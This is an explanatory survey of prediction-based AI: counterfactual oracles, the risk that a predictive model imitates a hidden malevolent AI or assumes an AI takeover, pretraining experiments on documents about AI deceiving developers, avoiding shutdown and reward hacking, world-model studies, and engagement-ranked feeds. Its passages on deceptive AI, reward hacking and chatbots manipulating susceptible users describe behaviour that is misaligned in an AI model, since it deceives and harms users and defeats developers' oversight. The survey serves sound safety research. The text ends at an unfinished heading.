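In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When the network's forecast was hidden from investors, a company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When the forecast was published, the company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast, so one that would have made 10 made 13 after a forecast of 10. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if investors did not see its forecasts.

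A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. That is a drawback for an investor, but it suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. The oracle can predict a 95% chance that a bank will fail if nobody reads the forecast, and its score does not fall when a regulator reads it and rescues the bank.

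The design has practical drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. People must also be able to find out the truth in the hidden cases. For example, an oracle can learn to forecast whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment even when the answer is hidden. Users also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

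Hubinger and colleagues add that if other companies run similar predictors, hiding one system's answer does not remove the influence of forecasts like it. They also worry about asking a language model to imagine that people ignore a powerful predictor. People rarely would, so the model may infer that something strange is going on, such as an AI having already taken control. They conclude that the model would have to predict a world without any powerful AI. A random process that hides real answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, partly avoids this second problem because the hidden cases really occur, but it does not remove the influence of other predictors.

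Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider harmless, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to do anything. But people read the answer, so naming a company can push up its share price and make the forecast true.

### Predicting a dangerous author

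A language model raises a different worry because it predicts text, and text has authors. Hubinger and colleagues suggest thinking of a capable language model as a predictor of whatever might appear in its training data. On this view, the model uses the prompt as evidence of what kind of document it is continuing, so its output depends on the author it infers.

As AI improves, it becomes more plausible that an AI wrote a given text. Similarly, an exceptionally strong game of chess probably came from two exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. In one test by Hubinger and colleagues, a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote a bland article about the future of AI. When they prompted it to name the author, it answered "an AI writer".

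The suggested danger comes from asking a predictive model for something extraordinary, such as a document presenting a complete solution to the problem of making powerful AI safe. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden, malevolent AI that would publish such a document to mislead its readers, and 1 in 10,000 to human researchers finishing a real solution within the year. Given that the document exists, the AI is about ten times as likely as the researchers to have written it, so the model's best prediction is the misleading version. If the researchers had a 1 in 10 chance of writing it, the probability that the AI wrote it would be only about 1%.

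A predictor that imitates a harmful agent can be dangerous even if the predictor is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues argue that one shouldn't trust the advice even of a person who is doing their best to imitate a malevolent superintelligence. When software carries out a model's output as commands, a good imitation of a harmful agent does what the agent would have done.

Hubinger and colleagues consider many ways to keep the predicted author human. A user could ask only for work that people might plausibly produce, or restrict the model to data from before powerful AI existed. The prompt could also describe a world in which AI progress has stopped, for example because of a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to carry on working. All of these share a weakness, because a prompt can supply only observations, such as news reports of the war, and a sufficiently capable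 AI could have faked them. The prompt therefore can't lower the probability of such an AI below the model's starting estimate. Without a remedy, asking a model to predict the future is safe mainly if the future was going to be safe anyway.

Even so, "Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023) describes careful prompting of predictive models as the safest known way to get work from AI at or slightly above human level. It argues that training is more likely to produce a system that really pursues its training objective when that objective is simple, as prediction is.

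How seriously to take this worry depends on whether language models reason about the hidden sources of documents. The evidence that GPT-3.5 did so was weak. When asked for a text from the future, it wrote from the standpoint of its own time, and it often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues were writing about future models, so these results don't refute their argument, but the argument went well beyond the evidence.

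### Does text about dangerous AI make models worse?

A more modest version of the argument is easier to test. Pretraining data contain much fiction and commentary in which AI systems lie, seize power or resist their makers. A model that learns from this text to predict how "an AI" behaves might behave that way itself when it is prompted as an AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy and suggests filtering such text out. It also cites a 2025 finding that training models on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) makes them reward hack.

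Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiment on pretraining. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in their training data about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text after a filter removed documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the data. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The third model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the fourth's showed them behaving well.

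The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. They had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles about AI safety. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect extended to other scenarios.

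| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, which extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised misaligned choices by six percentage points in scenarios that matched the documents and had no such effect elsewhere. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51% looks more like a lack of preference than a learned preference for misaligned actions. Filtering helped, but it removed general discussion of AI as well as frightening discussion, so it is unclear which removal mattered. Tice and colleagues also lacked the resources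 to train each model more than once, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

Post-training weakened the effects but did not remove them. All four models went through the same further training on conversations and preferred answers. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra bad examples was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model represents clearly. If that explanation is right, removing every frightening story from the data could make models behave worse.

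Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout: the post-trained model made misaligned choices about 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples were there from the start. The good examples lowered scores on ordinary tests of ability by two to four percentage points. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

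A different kind of document may work better against that problem. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that in 2025 MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic found emergent misalignment under realistic conditions. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent. The wider misbehaviour disappeared after the model was trained on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being a bad AI. Together with the results of Tice and colleagues, this is decent evidence that what a model has read about AI affects how it acts. But Tice and colleagues tested small models on choices between two options, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often a leading model would misbehave in real work.

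### Scientist AI, and models that no longer only predict

Some researchers want to build powerful systems that only predict. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argue that AI companies are taking a needless risk by building agents, which plan and act on their own. They propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. It could help human researchers, and it could also act as a guardrail by checking what an AI agent is about to do.

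A system that estimates what is true, rather than what somebody would write, would avoid imitating a dangerous author. But its forecasts would still influence events. For example, if a guardrail blocks every action it rates as dangerous, nobody learns whether those ratings were right, just as a rule that denies patients a treatment hides any improvement in that treatment.

People could also make the predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Hubinger and colleagues describe what can go wrong if the predictor forecasts only what cameras will show. Someone who always picks the plan predicted to produce the happiest-looking people on camera may end up with people who only look happy there. To avoid this, a Scientist AI would have to report the actual state of the world, including parts that no sensor records,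 and its training would need some way to reward that.

Today's models are not pure predictors, so these arguments apply to them only in part. Post-training teaches a model to answer as one particular assistant, which makes a prompt less likely to get it to write as a malevolent author. However, the traces of pretraining that Tice and colleagues found suggest that the assistant's character comes partly from the pretraining text. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether prediction is the right way to describe a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such a model also loses the protection of learning only from fixed text. If its reward depends on how people react to its answers, training directly reinforces answers that get the rewarded reaction, even if the model has not worked out anything about its own influence.

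## Does learning to predict lead to understanding?

The more alarming arguments about oracles assume that a predictor can work out how readers will respond to its forecast, or who probably wrote the document it is continuing. People disagree about whether training on next-token prediction can teach a model to do this, partly because they use "understanding" for several different abilities.

Knowing the streets of a city can involve several abilities. A visitor who follows the directions "north, north, east" and knows which corner they have reached is tracking their current position. To find a way round a closed bridge, the visitor has to use the same knowledge in a new task. A resident might also be able to explain why a street bends where it does. For both of them, the word "Broadway" refers to an actual street, whereas a system that has only read about the city may know it merely as a word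 that turns up near other words. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a satellite navigation device tracks a car and reroutes it well but cannot explain why the streets are laid out as they are.

Most experiments test whether models track states and use what they know in new tasks. Much of the philosophical argument is instead about explaining things and connecting words to the world, so striking experimental results often don't change philosophers' views.

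### The case for yes

In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, asked the audience to imagine a complicated detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the criminal. To predict the next word well, a reader has to have followed the plot and worked out from the clues who the criminal is. Similarly, predicting the last line of a worked physics problem requires understanding the physics, and predicting the next line of a quarrel requires understanding what the two people want. On this view, a system that keeps getting better at predicting all kinds of text has to get better at understanding what the texts are about.

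The link between prediction and compression gives a more general version of the argument. Pachocki treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. A file listing the product of every pair of three-digit numbers would have 810,000 lines. A program that stored the answers would take up a lot of room, while a program that multiplies is a few lines long, reproduces the whole file and also works for numbers outside it. When a simple rule produced the data, the best compressor contains that rule. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team likewise reasons that a model that predicts unseen data well must have discovered structure in it, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. The idealised form of this reasoning is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter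 ones.

This is a good argument about perfect predictors, but real training only lowers the average loss. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally likely suspects. A model that gives each suspect the same probability has a loss of 3 bits on the culprit's name, while one that gives the culprit a probability of 93% has a loss of about 0.1 bits. Solving the case therefore lowers the average loss over the book by about 0.00003 bits per token. Learning spelling, style and stock phrases lowers it far more, so one would expect a model to learn those first. Training still rewards solving mysteries, and millions of texts repeat that reward in many forms. How much a given model has learned from it is an empirical question.

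### The case for no

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that learning to predict does not lead to understanding in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the line and answers in one person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander reports being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no way to tell what would help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

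Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. Intentions concern things outside language, so they conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given. When they asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, what someone chased by a bear should do with only some sticks, its answers were useless.

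Today's chatbots answer that question sensibly, so the example was a poor forecast of what text-trained systems would be able to do. People have written far more about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever send by telegraph. The conceptual claim is harder to refute, because an octopus that had read every survival manual would still never have touched a stick. How much that matters depends on whether understanding a word requires direct experience of what it refers to. Most people who have never seen a volcano seem to understand the word through other words, but they have at least seen fire and mountains. Many current models also learn from images and act through software tools, so the argument no longer covers all of their training.

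Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, objects to token prediction for a different reason. In a 2022 paper he wrote that machine learning systems need enormous numbers of trials, whereas animals and people learn "internal models of how the world works". He proposes training machines to predict an abstract representation of what comes next, leaving out details that nobody could foresee. Given a film of a street, such a system would predict where a car is going but not how every leaf moves.

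In later talks LeCun added an argument about accumulating errors. If each token has a 1% chance of taking an answer irretrievably off course, a 500-token answer has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of staying on course. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can never recover from one. A model that goes back and corrects a step, or uses software to check its work, violates the second assumption.

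A reply from 2026 rejects the contrast between language models and world models. It treats a language model as a very restricted world model, whose states are all possible sequences of tokens and whose only action is to append one more. Methods that predict several tokens at once, a summary of the coming text, or the network's own next internal state fall between ordinary language models and LeCun's proposal. Developers who move towards LeCun's proposal give up the internet's ready supply of training text and an architecture well suited to tokens. The reply removes the sharp line between the two kinds of model, but a model of how text continues need not contain a model of what the text describes, and finding out whether it does requires an experiment.

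### Board positions inside an Othello model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran such an experiment on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

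On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all games, from the training data.

The researchers examined the model with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to infer a fact from the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Here the fact was whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while probes of the same type misclassified 26% on an untrained network.

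A probe may find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed, for example, a black disc in place of a white one. They then checked whether the model's predictions fitted the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the average number of wrong moves fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. The intervention worked even for positions that legal play can never reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the board to choose its moves.

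Later work strengthened the result. Simple linear probes had failed in the original study, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they succeed when they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of by colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. Next-token prediction can evidently teach a model to track the state of a small world.

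### A street map with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues used a larger world, a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated turn-by-turn directions between them, and trained models to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and another from random wandering.

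By the usual measures, all the models had learned the city's layout. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path on 97% of new trips.

The researchers then tried a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes for both. The models scored between 0.05 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect. In a separate test, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one, much as a closed road might force a driver to turn elsewhere.

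| Training routes | Same-corner score | Trips completed, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that a model's directions implied. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. Occasional mistakes by a model with an accurate map therefore would not explain the results.

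That map came from the model trained on random wandering, which was also the one that coped with detours. So an incoherent map does not always cause failure, and the training data seem to matter at least as much as the objective. Data made up only of shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The results for Othello were similar. The model trained on random games did well on the stricter tests and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games may be worse training data because they leave so many possible positions unexplored.

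### Why low error on familiar data cannot settle the question

The same paper gives an example of a model that predicts well with no information about the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. The model always gives each column a probability of one in seven. A column is a legal move unless it is full, and no column is full in more than 99% of positions, so the model passes a test of legal moves almost perfectly. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the model also has the lowest possible loss (about 2.8 bits a move) until the first column fills up.

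Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has completely recovered the rules if its next-token predictions are exactly right in every reachable position. A model whose predictions are almost right may not have, because two positions can permit the same moves for hundreds of turns before a difference shows, and a model that confuses them loses almost no accuracy in the meantime.

In most familiar cases, a shortcut and the real structure give the same prediction. Testing a model on more of these cases, or finding a lower average error on them, therefore cannot show which of the two it has learned. A useful test has to include cases where the predictions differ, as the detours did. Large language models can also give correct answers without having learned the real structure. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved all the researchers' puzzles about seating three people in a row. But when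 two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often allowed different further clues after each set, and it scored only 0.21 on the test for this.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also covers falling apples and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits takes the same step from prediction to explanation.

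Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model of 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. The model's R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. They reasoned that a model which had found Newton's mechanics should learn this quickly, but its force predictions were poor.

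To see what rule the model was applying, the researchers used software to find the formula that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The software produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. For a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the software found Newton's law every time.

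The test is a little unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so no predictor could have recovered the full force from the paths. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict the data. But the positions clearly show distance, and the formulas got that wrong too. The result fits the worry about compression, since several rules may compress the same data about equally well while only one of them carries over to new problems.

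Vafa and colleagues applied the same kind of test to Othello. They trained models further on small data sets that assigned an arbitrary label to each board position, then checked whether the models gave the same label to games that reached the same board. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 after learning Othello and 0.71 without having learned it. When they trained models to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still implied exactly the right legal moves. The models had apparently recovered as much of the board as their original task of predicting moves required. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a model used its representation of the board to predict moves, since it didn't need the representation for anything else.

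### What would help a predictor learn the structure?

Some 2026 work is more encouraging. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2026) asked whether next-token prediction can produce a model good enough to plan with. STRIPS is a standard way of describing actions by what must be true before them and what changes after them. For example, picking up a block requires an empty hand and a block with nothing on top of it, and leaves the hand full. The researchers trained transformers only on lists of actions from five worlds described in this way. They then extracted the rules the transformers had learned and gave them to ordinary planning software, which could use them to reach goals from starting points that had never appeared in training.

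That is understanding in the sense of using knowledge in a new task, though in tiny worlds with exact rules. The results depended a good deal on the network's design. A transformer with "stick-breaking" attention, which favours the most recent relevant item, learned almost perfectly. Standard transformers failed on action lists longer than those they had trained on, yet the rules extracted from one of them worked on long lists too, so that model had learned the structure but could not reliably apply it.

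Changing the objective can also help. Next-token training does little to make a model treat two histories alike unless they share the next step. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained models to predict up to four steps ahead on networks of 100 nodes. For routes with the same goal and next position, the similarity of the models' internal states rose from 0.29 to 0.44. As a side effect, a toy model that had seen only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E also began to predict a direct step from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. The researchers reduced such illegal shortcuts by also training the model to predict its own later internal states, which is closer to what LeCun recommends.

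*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks to the inductive biases of transformers to explain why the law of gravitation failed to emerge. These biases are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Earlier work supports the idea. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data after its designers had built his laws of motion into it. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *From Word to World* (2026), language models trained to simulate five text-based environments captured how those environments behave, though the benefits depended on how much of the possible behaviour the training had covered. Low loss alone seems a poor guide to whether a model has found the underlying structure, but varied data and a suitable network make it more likely that it has.

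### Could a perfect world model still fall short?

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, draw on the philosophy of science to argue that a model could represent every state and every rule correctly and still fall short of human understanding. They dispute the idea that having a world model amounts to understanding, but they do not claim that AI cannot understand.

One of their examples is a computer made of dominoes, invented by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Someone lines up 641 dominoes as the input and pushes the first. The chains are laid out to test whether any smaller number other than 1 divides 641, and a certain domino falls only if one does. That domino stays up. A world model that tracks each domino can be used to show that it stayed up because its neighbours did, and that they stayed up because of their own neighbours. But the explanation a person wants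 is that 641 is a prime number, which isn't in any list of standing and fallen dominoes.

Gupta and Pruthi's second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré distinguished checking each step of a proof from seeing why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi list abilities that go with the second, such as picking out the key step, explaining why a construction was natural to try, and outlining the proof. Their third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they argue that someone who can picture the jumps but doesn't know that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies has not understood the theory.

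One could reply that a world model's states might include "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can count as a state, no evidence could count against the claim that world models amount to understanding. That doesn't seem to follow. A researcher can choose an abstract fact in advance, train a probe for it, alter the model's representation of it, and check whether the output changes in the right way, as Li and colleagues did with Othello discs. The claim that a network represents primality could fail such a test.

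Their cases are more convincing as suggestions for further tests. A model that predicts the dominoes might be unable to explain what the machine is for, and we could find out by asking it. A fluent answer should be treated with the same suspicion as a legal Othello move, since the explanation may have been in the model's training data. Asking about a machine that nobody has written about would be a fairer test.

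### Predictive loss as a measure of capability

Nobody can run a street-map test on everything a large language model has learned, so a single number that tracked its abilities would be very useful. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as that number and called for developers to use it in shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

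OpenAI's own record gives the proposal some support. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity on the company's fixed sample of code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain, of the independent evaluator METR, date the start of the recent, faster fall in loss to February 2026, the same year that AI transformed mathematics.

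Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss describes only the pretrained model, so it doesn't reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning, such as solving scientific problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives figures for four OpenAI models, including a capability index on which higher is better.

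| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Both scored far above GPT-4o, though their prediction loss was practically the same. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their capability index rose from 130 to 140.

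The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so he concludes that nearly all of the company's progress over that time must have come from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the effect for models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best models overall (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could only about halve the speed of progress.

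Loss also depends on how a company splits text into tokens and on what text it uses. Each company has measured its models on its own code, so one can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values. A developer under a cap could change the reported loss by adjusting the training recipe or the test format. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. One reason to agree is that reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining on fixed text, can reward a system for steering events.

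Loss is still probably the cleanest measure of progress across successive pretrained models from one company, when they are scored on the same text. It is a much weaker guide to what the finished product can do. Because it is an average over familiar text, it also can't distinguish a model that has learned the underlying structure from one with a better collection of shortcuts.

### What the theorems of 2026 show

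AI proved major mathematical theorems in 2026. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. Earlier that month, an AI research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers.

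The systems could not have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them before. Whether or not this counts as understanding, a system first trained to predict the next token can go on to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. People who concluded from the octopus argument that such systems would never be very capable were wrong.

The proofs do not show that prediction was the cause. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, and the finished model can reason at great length, try many approaches and discard those that fail. Lean identifies exactly which steps are wrong, feedback that no archive of text provides. People also contributed. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI observed that mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at a loss of 0.76,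 but this doesn't separate the causes, because newer models tend to have better post-training as well as lower loss.

To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers could take several pretrained models with different losses, give them identical post-training, tools and computing time, and compare what they could prove. They would also have to vary the post-training while holding the pretrained model fixed. The Sonnet models and OpenAI's o-series come close to this second comparison, and they suggest that post-training contributes a great deal. Reinforcement learning may still mainly draw out knowledge that the model already learned through prediction, as Pachocki believes. The published figures fit that view about as well as they fit the view that reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

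Poincaré's distinction applies here too. A certificate from Lean establishes that every step of a proof is valid, but a reader could have 17 million valid steps and still not see why the theorem is true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through the proof of that conjecture and understood it. Mathematicians can now test directly whether the system that found a proof can pick out the proof's key idea and use it on a different problem.

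### Two opposite risks

A shallow model is dangerous because its failures are hard to foresee. The taxi model that learned from shortest routes completed 99% of its trips under normal conditions, but only 69% when one turn in a hundred was changed. Tests on ordinary trips alone would have made it look reliable. An AI agent that handles routine payments or prescriptions might have the same weakness, and its users would discover it in unusual cases, where mistakes are often most harmful. Developers can reduce this risk by training on more varied situations and by testing with deliberate disruptions, like the changed turns that exposed the taxi model's weakness.

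A model that understands people well poses a different risk, because the better it predicts how someone will respond, the more precisely it can choose words to influence them. The same ability lets a tutoring program identify where a student has gone wrong, so whether it helps or harms people depends largely on what training has rewarded. In some experiments, described in a later section, chatbots trained on users' approval learned to single out the users who were easiest to manipulate.

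Doubts about whether AI really understands are therefore not very reassuring. A feed can hold a reader's attention using only good statistics about which posts get replies, just as the taxi model could find the shortest route without a sound map. Influencing most people in ordinary situations may require only the shallow prediction that current systems already do well. A system that relies on such prediction would be least reliable with people unlike those in its data, including someone in a crisis that few others have written about.

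## What do feeds ranked by predicted engagement do to their readers?

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would show users more from friends and family and less professionally made content. He predicted that they would spend less time on the site but get more out of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change using internal company documents. The News Feed team's new goal was to increase "meaningful social interactions". A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five and a substantial comment for 30. The company also had a commercial reason for the change, since comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017.

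In Facebook's tests, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using the site each day mostly improved. But quarrels also produce comments. The head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that a list mocking things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals spread poorly. One Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. When Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

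Facebook's data scientists blamed the heavy weight on reshares, and in spring 2020 the company reduced part of that weight for posts on civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the fix if it reduced engagement by much. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company has a team to limit the damage.

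The documents are good evidence of how publishers and parties responded, though the Polish figure is a party's own estimate and BuzzFeed was losing traffic. They are weaker evidence about readers, because they don't compare people who had the new feed with similar people who didn't.

### Why clicks can mislead

A company can misread its users even if it only wants to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

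In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side gains v from an average post while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time. After each post there is a probability q that it wants more. But with probability p a post appeals to the impulsive side, and then the user reads the next one automatically, even if the reflective side has had enough. The averages for one visit are:

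posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts that the user wanted to read, and the second covers those read on impulse. If v is 1.5 and W is 1, each wanted post brings a net gain of 0.5 and each post read on impulse brings a loss of 1.

| Feed | Posts wanted | Posts read on impulse | Posts read in total | Value to the user |
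|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer (p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Posts that are harder to stop reading (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Posts that are harder still to stop reading (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

A company that measures session length sees the same 40% improvement in the second and third rows, although one change helps the user and the other removes most of the visit's value. If the company keeps moving in the harmful direction, sessions lengthen to 15 posts and a visit becomes worth nothing. Beyond that the user quits, which could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

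Posts that appeal to impulse aren't always bad for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a case in which people enjoy such posts more on reflection too, so engagement and value rise together up to a point. Their model assumes that the reflective side is the real person, which is disputable, and it doesn't estimate how much actual scrolling is impulsive. Session lengths can't provide that estimate either. An obvious next step is to ask people about the posts.

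### What Twitter's algorithm selected

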